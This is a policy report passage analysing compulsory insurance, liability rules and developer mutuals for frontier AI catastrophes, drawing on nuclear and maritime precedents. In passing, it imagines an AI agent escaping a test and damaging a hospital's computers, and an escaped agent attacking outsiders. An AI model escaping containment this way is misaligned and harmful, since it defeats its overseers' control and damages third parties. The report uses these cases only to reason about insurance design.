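Reactors share designs, as the 19 boiling-water reactors do, but a flaw in a shared design causes an accident only at a plant where something else also goes wrong, such as a flood or a loss of power. A faulty update to an AI model, by contrast, can reach all its users on the same day.

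The nuclear insurers depend on an existing licensing regulator, the NRC. The Act makes cover compulsory for the plants that the NRC licenses, and the insurers use each plant's regulatory record to set its premium. Owners also give the NRC their estimates of accident costs when they apply to renew their licences.

No American agency licenses frontier AI models the way the government licenses nuclear plants, so AI insurers would have to gather more of the evidence themselves and try to enforce basic safety rules that nuclear insurers can leave to the government. We can therefore learn something from nuclear power about what insurers can add to a strong regulator, but almost nothing about whether they could replace one. Trout likewise presents insurance for AI catastrophes as an addition to regulation, not a full substitute.

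After a major release of radiation, investigators can usually identify the plant and measure where the contamination went. It is much harder to prove that radiation caused a particular person's cancer, especially when the illness appears decades later. Some plaintiffs in the past ten years have blamed their illnesses on exposure in the 1960s.

These disputes are expensive. Between 1957 and 2018 the pool spent about $371 million on lawyers and investigations and $151 million on payments to claimants, or roughly $2.50 in expenses for every dollar of compensation. Because the policy's limit includes legal costs, spending on lawyers reduces the amount available for victims.

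Victims of AI harm could have even more trouble proving what caused it. If someone uses several models to plan a cyberattack, each developer can say that another model gave the important help, or that the attacker would have succeeded without any. Channelling would settle which policy pays once the company whose model caused the damage is known, but it wouldn't help a court identify that model. The insurer couldn't identify it either without good records.

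## Designing an insurance mandate for frontier developers

A legislature that wanted to require insurance for frontier AI, as Congress did for nuclear power, would have to decide who must buy it, what it must cover and what happens if nobody will sell it. Trout's 2025 article compares two possible laws. He expects the first to achieve very little and the second to create an insurer that specialises in AI catastrophes.

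### Trout's two designs

| Choice | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | A wide range, including small, frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes named in the law |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers must cover the named catastrophes, such as infrastructure failures and biological attacks |
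| Insurers allowed | Any, including captives | No pure captives, and only insurers with a strong credit rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best |

Trout thinks insurers would readily sell the shallow cover. Several would compete for customers and claims data, which would hold prices down, and most would wait for claims before studying the risk closely. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Even if it didn't, catastrophes would be a small part of a small policy. Someone in the industry told Trout that an insurer might at best form a working group on catastrophes, and at worst add them to an overworked employee's duties. One benefit he sees is that insurers would separate AI cover from their other policies sooner, so businesses would know what they had bought.

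With $2 billion at stake on each of a few customers, an insurer would have reason to model the accidents in advance and study each developer closely. Trout also proposes that the law require insurers to search systematically for new threats, perhaps with the government. He expects such an insurer to fit into the government's emergency plans better than a general insurer would, which could help victims get money quickly.

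The two designs differ in every respect, so comparing them doesn't show which differences matter most. The rules on exclusions and captives are probably the most important, because without them a developer could meet a $2 billion requirement with a policy that excludes every catastrophe or with one issued by its own subsidiary.

### Who must insure, and against what

An insurance mandate could use the definition of a large frontier developer in California's S.B. 53, which covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. That definition includes OpenAI and Anthropic but excludes a start-up that has raised $1 billion and sold nothing, even though its victims would need insurance the most.

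Trout suggests that if the law covers smaller developers too, the required coverage limit could rise with their activity. That would make the insurance affordable, but a model with few customers can still be dangerous if someone steals it. A legislature could instead set the limit by the computing power used in training, and lower it when independent tests show that a model lacks dangerous abilities.

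*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that each policy cover a developer's whole business. This would avoid the gap in policies that cover only listed models, which leave any other model uninsured. The insurer would reassess the risk after a large change, such as a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights or the discovery of abilities beyond those already tested. The existing policy would cover ordinary updates.

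The law also has to define the catastrophes. In 2024 Trout called them "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. He suggested defining them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat, or the people and property affected.

A definition based only on the size of the loss would leave victims unsure for months whether the special rules applied to them. A list of threats gives a quicker answer but can miss a new kind of attack. A law could use both, so that an event qualifies if it involves a listed threat or if losses pass, say, $500 million.

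The words "easily could have caused" extend the rules to near misses. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and does $3 million of damage to a hospital's computers before someone stops it. The hospital could claim under the special rules, and the insurer would learn from the claim. But lawyers could argue for years about what might easily have happened, so an agency should have to decide quickly whether an event qualifies. The NRC makes this decision for nuclear accidents, and it decided that Three Mile Island did not meet its definition of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Drafters of an AI law should check that their definition would include an accident that serious.

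### What $2 billion of cover would cost

Insurers gave Trout annual rates of 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That is 0.2 to 0.3 percent of Anthropic's $65 billion in annual revenue, but four to nearly seven times Mistral's 2025 revenue.

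The rates might not hold for so large a policy. They could be lower, partly because small accidents never reach the upper part of the cover. In the earlier example, a developer has a 10 percent chance of an incident each year, with losses of at least $100 million and a tail of a = 1. The first $500 million of cover would pay out an average of $26 million a year, or 5.2 percent of its limit. The next $1.5 billion would pay out an average of $14 million a year, or 0.9 percent.

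But the insurer also needs capital for the upper part, and if most insurers refuse to sell it, the few that are willing can set a high price. Suppose the first $500 million of cover costs 8 percent a year, or $40 million. If the other $1.5 billion costs 5 percent, the annual total is $115 million, and if it costs 15 percent, the total is $265 million. Even the higher total is only 0.4 percent of Anthropic's revenue. For the richest developers, then, finding a willing insurer is a bigger problem than the price.

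A law could therefore start with a coverage limit that developers can buy, perhaps $300 million to $500 million, and raise it to $2 billion on a fixed schedule. Until then, developers would have to show that they could pay the difference themselves. The insurer's legal costs should not count against the limit, since the nuclear pool has spent far more on lawyers and investigations than on compensation.

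### Strict, exclusive and limited liability

Insurance does little without liability, and a legislature could remove that liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If such a developer caused a disaster by being careless but not reckless, its $2 billion policy would pay the victims nothing.

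Trout's 2024 proposal goes the other way. For critical AI occurrences, it would combine compulsory insurance with liability that is strict, exclusive and limited.

Under Trout's version of strict liability, the developer would lose most defences based on the victims' own conduct, but could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the damage afterwards. Trout reasons that developers can usually prevent these accidents more cheaply than anyone else, and that this advantage grows as models become more autonomous.

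Under exclusive liability, as with channelling in nuclear power, only the developer would owe damages, even if a cloud company or a customer had contributed to the harm. A company that connected an AI agent to a power station without any safeguards would then owe nothing. The law could reduce this problem by letting the developer's insurer recover money from reckless customers.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published model bills with two other approaches. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm on the grounds that their work is ultra-hazardous. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would treat frontier models as products and allow joint and several liability across the companies that make and supply them. Victims would have more companies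 to collect from and could recover the full amount from any one of those liable, but each company would want its own insurance, a problem that channelling avoids.

Third, Trout proposes capping the developer's liability. He argues that bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so a cap set well above the developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would leave victims better off than they are now. He thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap.

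A $20 billion cap on liability works for a start-up with $1 billion, which could never pay a judgment that large anyway. But it would be far below Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In the earlier example, a shutdown plan that keeps losses from growing past $20 billion was worth $19 million a year to a developer that rich, but with the cap it would be worth nothing. A cap should therefore be higher than the richest developer's assets, and rise with them. A legislature could also leave liability uncapped without making a $2 billion policy any larger, since an insurer never owes more than its policy's limit.

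### Captives, bonds and trust funds

A captive benefits its parent company because it files less paperwork than an ordinary insurer, charges no outside insurer's profit margin and can buy reinsurance directly. But Trout expects it to do little about overconfident founders or the race between developers, because the parent controls it. A captive also has no other customers who would worry about its credit rating, so the parent can push it to take risks that an independent insurer would refuse.

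A simple ban on captives is easy to evade. An insurer with an A rating can issue the $2 billion policy and then reinsure 95 percent of it with the developer's captive, a practice called fronting. Outsiders then have only $100 million at stake. A secret promise by the developer to repay the insurer would have the same effect. The law should therefore specify how much unrelated companies must stand to lose after all reinsurance and side agreements.

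Some laws don't require insurance if a company can show in another way that it could pay for an accident. American rules for underground fuel tanks, for example, accept a surety bond, a trust fund or evidence of sufficient assets.

| Proof | Where victims' money comes from | Outsider with a reason to inspect safety |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets | The developer | None |
| Trust fund | Money the developer has already set aside with a trustee | None, since the trustee only looks after the money |
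| Surety bond | A surety company, which then recovers it from the developer | The surety, but only if it doubts the developer can repay it |
| Outside insurance | The insurer | The insurer, for losses up to its limit |

A surety company guarantees someone else's debt. If it issued a $2 billion bond for Anthropic, it would mostly check that Anthropic could repay the $2 billion, and would have little interest in how Anthropic's AI agents behaved during tests. It would care more about safety at a start-up, because an accident might leave the start-up bankrupt and unable to repay. But it would probably ask for collateral first, and with full collateral it could stop worrying about the start-up's safety too.

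These rules can still improve incentives. In the earlier example, monitoring that halved the chance of an incident was worth $17 million a year to a start-up with $1 billion. If the law required the start-up to hold $2 billion, the monitoring would be worth $20 million a year. With a $2 billion insurance policy that gave no discount for monitoring, it would be worth only $2 million. Requiring minimum assets is therefore a better incentive than requiring insurance from a company that can't tell safe developers from dangerous ones.

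Minimum asset requirements are not necessarily cheaper than insurance, though. At the cost of capital in the earlier pricing example, keeping $2 billion in government bonds costs a developer $120 million a year, the same as insuring that amount at 6 percent. Holding more money also won't correct founders who underestimate the danger. A legislature could require insurance for the first $2 billion of losses and minimum assets for losses above that. The insurance requirement would mean that someone outside the company has to examine it.

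Another alternative is a compensation fund like the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. A similar AI fund might tax computing power. It could pay victims quickly, but a careful developer would owe the same tax as a careless one. Trout thinks such a fund makes sense only alongside strict regulation.

### If nobody sells the cover

When insurance is compulsory and nobody will sell it, the mandate effectively bans the activity it covers. CSIS gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. When ships carrying Iranian oil couldn't get insurance, they couldn't unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

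An AI developer could be shut out for reasons unrelated to its safety. After a bad hurricane season, insurers might have less capital and drop their newest and strangest risks first. Trout says that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory". Weil is less worried about developers having to slow down. If a company can't afford the premium for what it wants to do, he argues, the system is working. His argument holds when the premium reflects the company's own risk, but it doesn't apply when insurers refuse to cover any developer at any price.

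When insurers refuse to cover a developer, regulators could check whether they cover other developers to tell if the problem lies with that developer or with the insurance market. If insurers cover four developers and refuse the fifth, the fifth probably has a problem to fix, but if they refuse all five, the market has failed.

To prepare for that failure, Trout would have the government offer developers an incentive to form a mutual and threaten to set up a joint underwriting association if they didn't. In such an association, regulators can compel insurers to share risks they have refused individually. He expects the association to charge developers more than a mutual would and to spend less on preventing accidents.

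Insurers compelled to provide this coverage could probably afford it. Five policies of $2 billion each would put $10 billion at risk, less than 1 percent of the American industry's surplus. Insurers may still sue, or leave a state that tries this alone. Setting up the association would take time, so the law should specify what developers may do in the meantime. It could offer a temporary permit, with a lower coverage limit and government inspections, to a developer that shows that several unrelated insurers have refused to cover it.

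### Insurers or licensed verifiers?

Some scholars prefer private inspectors that don't sell insurance. The government would set safety goals and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers met them. Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball has proposed a version that the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Weil summarises their case: legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Competing specialists could keep their standards current, and the government could revoke the licence of any that passed developers too easily.

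Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities sought the most generous rating. He says Underwriters Laboratories avoids this problem, even though manufacturers now pay for its tests, because people who buy a toaster could be burned by it and so want strict tests. By contrast, an escaped AI agent might attack a company that was never the developer's customer.

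He also doubts that licensing the verifiers would help, because a government able to police them would need them much less. This overstates the problem, since checking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than doing every audit, and American regulators already inspect accounting firms by sampling their audits.

Weil instead proposes requiring insurance and leaving verification to the insurers, who could use their own experts or hire a specialist firm. Suppose a developer has $2 billion of cover and a fault that raises its yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. An insurer that misses the fault would pay an average of $10 million a year more in claims, while a verifier that doesn't insure the developer would lose nothing unless somebody found out.

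Weil concedes that for the most extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

Licensed verifiers have advantages that his comparison leaves out. They don't need to raise $2 billion in capital before they can start work. They can examine dangers for which a developer might never owe damages. A developer rich enough to ignore the threat of losing its insurance would still have to let them in.

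Weil also claims that the government wouldn't need expertise in AI to oversee insurers, because it would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. But somebody has to decide which developers need $2 billion of cover and which need $200 million. And an insurance regulator can't judge whether an insurer has enough capital for AI catastrophes without some idea of how likely they are.

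The two approaches can be combined. An insurer could accept tests only from licensed verifiers, and a verifier's report could help several insurers share a large policy.

### What California's SB 813 provides

An early version of SB 813, a California bill backed by Fathom, would have given developers legal protection if they met a private verifier's standards. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but a much weaker version became law on September 9.

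The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria for designating verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one. Verifiers can charge normal market rates, but their pay can't depend on the result of an assessment. This rule stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, but not from choosing a more lenient verifier the next year, which was Weil's main concern.

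If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an earlier audit of the system under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge might treat the audit as evidence of care, but the developer can still lose. The law doesn't mention insurance.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors who check compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state starting in 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not audit their own earlier work. An insurer could use those reports to investigate a claim if its contract with the developer gave it access.

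Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on September 18 that moved the deadline for the verifiers' criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. It also requires the agency to recommend by November 16, 2026, whether verifiers should work inside frontier developers' offices. An insurer could learn much more from an inspector working in those offices than from a yearly report.

### Bills in Congress, Europe and Britain

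Lawmakers have proposed many ways to make AI developers liable or subject them to audits, but few of the main proposals would require developers to carry insurance.

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law | Introduced September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act, US Senate | Make developers liable for negligence and, in some cases, without fault | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
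| FRONTIER Act, US House | Make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers | Introduced July 2026 |
| Senate negotiations | Make developers show that they take reasonable care, and let government auditors test their products | Under discussion, September 2026 |
| European Parliament resolution | Require operators of high-risk AI to insure | Adopted 2020, never became law |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Make it easier to prove fault in AI cases | Withdrawn in 2025 |

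Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the first of these bills. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes the second, which Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote. Her draft would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. Businesses harmed by a model could then claim more from its developer, whose insurer would have more to pay.

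The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to providing what an insurance mandate needs, because it would create licensed inspectors and federal oversight. Weil says an amendment could add an insurance requirement.

The Senate negotiations could make it harder for a state to mandate insurance. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that part of the proposal would block states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If those risks included catastrophic accidents, California's insurance requirement could be void. Donald Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules, so the proposal may not become law.

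Interest in liability grew during the autumn. Several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). On October 7, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). But Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* judged in October that Congress was unlikely to advance any of the competing proposals soon.

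American states enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, so one of them could contain a narrow insurance rule. Connecticut has approved a trial of up to five licensed verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

The European Parliament's 2020 resolution came closest to a general AI insurance mandate, but it would have capped compensation at €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage. Those caps are adequate for a faulty delivery robot but far too low for a catastrophe. When the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive two years later, it left compulsory insurance for a later review. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 9, 2026, makes producers of defective software liable without proof of carelessness, but it doesn't require them to carry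 insurance. It also compensates only individuals, so a company could not claim for lost production.

Britain requires motor insurance, and for self-driving cars the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The same rule would be useful for AI accidents, because victims wouldn't have to wait while companies argued over whose model failed. But Britain has no comparable insurance requirement for companies that train general-purpose models.

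### Would a mandate favour the richest developers?

A $2 billion policy costs Anthropic a fraction of a percent of its revenue, but the same policy could use up 12 to 20 percent of a $1 billion start-up's assets every year. The start-up might have to sell itself to a larger rival or stop training frontier models. Trout points out that letting companies insure themselves through captives would make this worse, because Google and Microsoft would do so cheaply while smaller rivals would have to look for cover that hardly anyone sells.

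Lower coverage limits for smaller developers would help them compete, but would also leave their victims with less compensation. If a start-up's model could cause a $10 billion accident, the start-up's size does not justify requiring only $200 million of coverage. The government could instead keep the limit at $2 billion and pay part of the premium for a few years. Taxpayers would then bear some of the cost of helping smaller developers compete, and the insurer would still have the full amount at stake.

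### Would it weaken public regulation?

Legislators might decide that insurers had AI safety under control and stop funding government experts. Trout takes this concern seriously but says that private rules can also support public ones. Companies may follow an insurer's rules more carefully if they expect the government to step in when those rules fail. Insurers and agencies can also combine their incident records.

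A mandate can reduce the risk by establishing that buying insurance is no defence in court, giving the government access to insurers' inspection reports, and using part of each premium to pay for public inspectors. If five developers each paid $120 million to $200 million a year in premiums, 5 percent of the total would provide $30 million to $50 million a year for inspectors.

Insurers might also lobby against wider liability, since it would increase the claims they pay. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence by insurers. The second point could work against him, because larger awards give insurers more reason to lobby. The study is better evidence, but it concerns an industry with many competing companies and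 millions of customers. A single AI insurer would share an interest in limiting liability with the few very rich developers it covered, and they could lobby together.

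## Forming a mutual insurer in which developers watch each other

Frontier developers could also own their insurer together, as a mutual. A mutual's policyholders supply its capital, elect its board and get back whatever money it doesn't need. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist of AIUC, gives the example of a fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. In a mutual of AI developers, an accident at one company would cost its rivals money, so they would have a reason to watch it.

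### How five developers could insure one another

Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss, and they form a mutual that shares losses equally. The mutual would pay an average of $1 billion a year in claims, so it charges each member $200 million a year. It builds up a reserve in years without accidents, but in its first year it has only $1 billion to pay a possible $10 billion claim. The members could deposit the other $9 billion at the start, which would cost them $540 million a year at the cost of capital in the earlier pricing example.

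It is cheaper to rely on calls, which members pay only after a loss, like the retrospective premiums that reactor owners owe. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual that insures American nuclear plants against damage to their own property, can make such calls on its members. In *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*, Clark (2015) sent regulators NEIL's 2014–15 policy for a two-reactor plant in Texas. The plant paid a premium of $4.785 million for up to $1.5 billion of cover. NEIL could also call for up to ten times that premium, another $47.85 million, to help pay for losses at any member's plant.

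If the AI mutual used the same multiple, each developer would owe a call of up to $2 billion. Five calls and the year's premiums would raise $11 billion, enough for one accident. If the developer responsible went bankrupt and missed its call, the mutual would be $1 billion short. After paying for one accident, the mutual would have almost no money left for a second in the same year.

A call raises only as much money as members can pay, and an AI disaster could hurt every developer's sales and share price in the same week. To guard against nonpayment, NEIL can demand security in advance, such as a bank's letter of credit or a cash deposit. Members have 20 business days to pay a call. If one defaults, NEIL can call for more from the others, up to each member's maximum. It can also end the defaulter's cover if the member still hasn't paid 15 days after a formal notice.

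A member can't escape a call by leaving, either. NEIL can bill it for losses in any year it was a member, until six years after that year ended. An AI mutual would need a similar rule, or developers would leave as soon as a rival had a serious accident.

The mutual would inspect a developer before admitting it and could require members to meet the four conditions drafted earlier, such as independent testing. If a member failed to meet one, the mutual could raise its premium, then refuse to cover its next model, and finally expel it. Expulsion would leave the public exposed to a careless, uninsured developer, so the mutual should have to warn the government first.

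### What sharing does to care

Before joining, a developer rich enough to pay for its own accident had an expected cost of $200 million a year (2 percent of $10 billion). Joining the mutual does not change this expected cost, which is now a fifth of the group's $1 billion, but the developer bears only $2 billion of the loss from its own accident.

Suppose a new safeguard costs $50 million a year and would halve a developer's chance of an accident. A developer outside the mutual would buy it, because it would save them $100 million a year. As a member, the same developer would save only $20 million, and the other $80 million would go to its four rivals. If all five decline to buy it, each continues to pay an average of $200 million a year.

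If the mutual requires the safeguard, each member pays $50 million for it and its average share of claims falls to $100 million. Even if inspections cost each member another $10 million, each member still saves $40 million a year. The mutual could get the same result by offering a large enough discount for the safeguard, but it would still have to check that the safeguard worked.

The benefit of sharing the risk depends on whether members' accidents are independent. If they are, exactly one accident happens in about 9 percent of years, and two or more happen in about 0.4 percent. Each developer exchanges a 2 percent chance of losing $10 billion for a 10 percent chance of losing at least $2 billion, which is a good trade for a company that could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one.

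If one cause affects all five developers, such as a newly discovered way to defeat everyone's safeguards, the losses total $50 billion. Split equally, each developer owes $10 billion, the same as it would have owed alone. With calls capped at $2 billion, a new mutual could pay only 22 cents of each dollar claimed.

### Why rivals could make good inspectors

Trout reports that scholars agree mutuals prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors, and that nearly all the best-known successes of regulation by insurance involve mutuals. Selection may explain some of this, because careful companies have more reason to form a mutual and can refuse to admit careless ones. But Trout argues that membership itself should also help, because members respond to pressure from their peers, know one another's business better than an outsider does, and keep the savings from accidents they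 prevent.

The last reason matters most for safety research. Suppose a $150 million project would produce a tool that cuts every developer's yearly chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. The tool would save each developer $50 million in the first year, so no developer would fund the project alone for that year's savings. A mutual could split the cost at $30 million per member, and every member would gain.

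Developers also employ most of the people who can judge a frontier model. Someone who trains such models can often tell whether a rival seriously tested for a dangerous ability or stopped as soon as the results looked good. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do in similar programmes.

But members may also profit from delaying each other's models. When one member halves its risk, each of the others saves only $20 million a year. If delaying a competitor's new model by a month would bring a rival $250 million in extra sales, the rival has a much stronger reason to report that the model is unsafe than to report truthfully. Engineers borrowed from developers should therefore advise, while permanent staff with no stake in any developer decide what the mutual will cover.

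### Nuclear peer reviews and the insurer behind them

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. By the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, it was inspecting, every two years, 104 reactors run by 26 companies, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Its reviewers include staff from other power companies, who take ideas back to their own plants.

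World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's president, Jim Ellis, told the commission investigating the spill that chief executives hear the criticism of their plants in person. In its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems. INPO also gives each plant a score, which affects what the plant pays the industry's collective insurer, presumably NEIL.

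Ellis credited this approach with helping to improve the industry. The average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. But this evidence comes from INPO's own president, and the NRC was tightening its rules over the same period. Reactors also went from producing about 63 percent of their maximum output in the 1980s to 91 percent, so owners made money from many of the same changes. By contrast, an AI developer that spends an extra month testing a model may lose sales.

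NEIL's contract gives the reviews some force. The Texas policy ends automatically if INPO suspends or cancels the plant's membership and the owner fails to tell NEIL within five business days. An owner that tells NEIL in time keeps its cover, but NEIL's board can cancel any policy with 60 days' notice.

NEIL also has milder penalties. If a plant's owner breaks one of its mandatory safety standards, NEIL can raise the owner's premium or deductible, normally after 30 days. It can also inspect a plant at any reasonable time and ask the owner to take dangerous equipment out of service. If the owner refuses, NEIL can immediately suspend cover for that equipment and for damage that a repair would have prevented. The owner still has to pay calls for other members' losses during the suspension. An AI mutual could similarly suspend cover for one model and leave the rest of the developer's policy in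 place.

The owner can't easily switch insurers, because the NRC requires this property insurance and only NEIL sells it. A plant that lost its cover would be breaking federal rules. The arrangement combines reviewers who understand reactors, an insurer that can charge more after a bad review, and a regulator that makes the insurance compulsory. But NEIL insures the owner's own plant, while an AI mutual would mostly pay for harm to outsiders, so its inspectors would have to act against members' interests more often.

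### Shipowners and law firms

Shipowners have long insured one another through protection and indemnity clubs, which pay for injured crew, oil spills, lost cargo and wrecks. About a dozen clubs cover roughly 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Each club pays the first part of a large claim, the clubs share the next part, and they jointly buy reinsurance for losses above that. If claims exceed premiums, a club can require its members to pay more.

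A club can send a surveyor to a ship and restrict the ship's cover until the owner repairs any defects. A ship also normally loses its cover if it loses its class, an independent body's certificate that the hull and machinery meet that body's standards. Owners can't easily do without a club, because uninsured ships have trouble trading, as those carrying Iranian oil did. It is hard to tell how much the clubs have improved safety, because governments, ports and the certifying bodies all inspect ships as well.

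Many of the largest American law firms also belong to mutuals, although they compete fiercely and could buy malpractice insurance commercially. To join, a firm must let people from rival firms learn about its finances, past claims and how it avoids conflicts of interest. So companies with valuable secrets can share sensitive information when they have a common liability. But a malpractice claim is far smaller than an AI catastrophe, and a law firm loses little if a rival learns how it checks for conflicts.

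| Mutual | What it can refuse | What it can punish | Why members stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEIL | Cover for dangerous equipment, or for a whole plant | Broken safety standards, with a higher premium or deductible | Federal rules require cover that only NEIL sells |
| Shipowners' clubs | Ships in bad condition or without class | Unrepaired defects, by restricting cover | Ships need proof of cover to trade |
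| Law firms' mutuals | Admission or renewal | Poor claims records, with a higher premium or deductible | Members value the advice and the terms, but could buy cover elsewhere |

Law firm mutuals are the weakest precedent for discipline, because a firm that its mutual rejects can go to a commercial insurer. An AI mutual would likewise have little power over a developer that could switch to a less demanding insurer.

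### Friedman's shared residual liability

A legislature could give developers a reason to watch one another without waiting for them to form a mutual. Friedman (2025) proposes a law to do this in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would owe the rest. He takes the idea from state guarantee funds, in which insurers cover a failed competitor's unpaid claims.

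Suppose a start-up with $1 billion in assets causes a $10 billion loss. It pays $1 billion and goes bankrupt. The other four developers owe the remaining $9 billion, or $2.25 billion each if they have equal shares. If a developer with Anthropic's $131.7 billion caused the same loss, it could pay all of it and its rivals would owe nothing.

Friedman argues that this avoids most moral hazard because the company responsible loses everything before anyone else pays. At present, the victims of a judgment-proof company bear the losses it can't cover, and they have no way to supervise the company. Under his law, its competitors would bear those losses, and the more reckless they believed the company to be, the harder they would press it to change.

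The argument about moral hazard is sound, but the start-up loses $1 billion either way, so its own incentive stays as weak as before. Any improvement has to come from its competitors, and the law alone would not give them access to its offices. Friedman expects developers to negotiate safety agreements that include outside audits and to share tools for controlling AI. A start-up that gained nothing from such an agreement could refuse to sign.

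He also considers letting the others pay before the responsible company is bankrupt, because its failure might interrupt valuable safety research or let a less scrupulous company buy its technology. The others' payments could then be treated as loans to the company. This exception looks dangerous, because every developer would claim that its research was too valuable to lose.

| | Shared residual liability | A mutual |
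|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every developer the law names | Developers that join, unless the law compels them |
| When rivals pay | Normally after the responsible developer runs out of money | As soon as a loss exceeds that developer's retention |
| Money collected in advance | None | Capital and premiums |
| Right to inspect | Only if developers agree to one | Part of the contract |
| Main penalty for carelessness | Bankruptcy after an accident | Higher premiums, suspension or expulsion before one |

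Mutual insurance would work well with residual liability. Friedman suggests that developers facing residual liability would form mutuals, with basic cover for those that met minimum standards and more for those that exceeded them. A developer that stayed out would still owe its share after a rival's accident.

Like insurance, this law would do little if courts rarely held AI developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. It might even make courts less likely to hold them liable, because rivals who had to pay whatever a start-up could not would have a reason to help its lawyers defeat the victims' claims.

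### Sharing fairly among a few unequal developers

Equal shares suit companies of similar size, but a start-up with $1 billion could not pay the $2 billion call in the example. If the members shared losses by revenue instead, a developer with 1 percent of the group's revenue would pay only $100 million towards any $10 billion loss. If its model were as dangerous as the others, its accidents would cost the other four members an average of $198 million a year, while it would pay an average of $8 million a year towards theirs. The other four would probably refuse to admit it or demand stricter conditions.

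The other developers might still want the smallest one in the mutual, because a disaster there could turn the public against all of them. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, the oil spill commission likewise found that the oil industry's reputation and perhaps its survival "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members".

Friedman would set each developer's share by its riskiness, estimated from computing power, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and AI revenue. The American government charges banks for deposit insurance in a similar way. But all three inputs measure size, so a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one with similar models. Friedman also warns that safety rules based on a fixed number of parameters can soon go out of date, because smaller models become dangerous too. A mutual could adjust each share using the results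 of its inspections.

Dividing votes among the members is as hard as dividing losses. If votes follow premiums, the one or two largest developers could control the mutual and use it much like a captive insurer. Under a rule of one vote per member, several small developers could commit a large one to paying for risks it considers reckless. Giving independent directors the deciding votes would reduce both problems. Trout and colleagues likewise want the mutual to be independent enough of each member to be a real check on the industry.

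### Trade secrets and competition law

*The spill report* warned that oil companies copying INPO would worry about exposing proprietary information. The power companies that founded INPO had less reason to worry, because most of them sold electricity in separate regions. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an engineer who saw a rival's new training method would remember it after returning to work.

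The mutual could employ permanent inspectors and bar them from joining a developer for some years after they left. Members would receive safety scores and accounts of incidents, without the technical details that make a model commercially valuable. NEIL handles claims disputes similarly. Its arbitration hearings are private, but other members can read the written decisions once NEIL removes anything proprietary.

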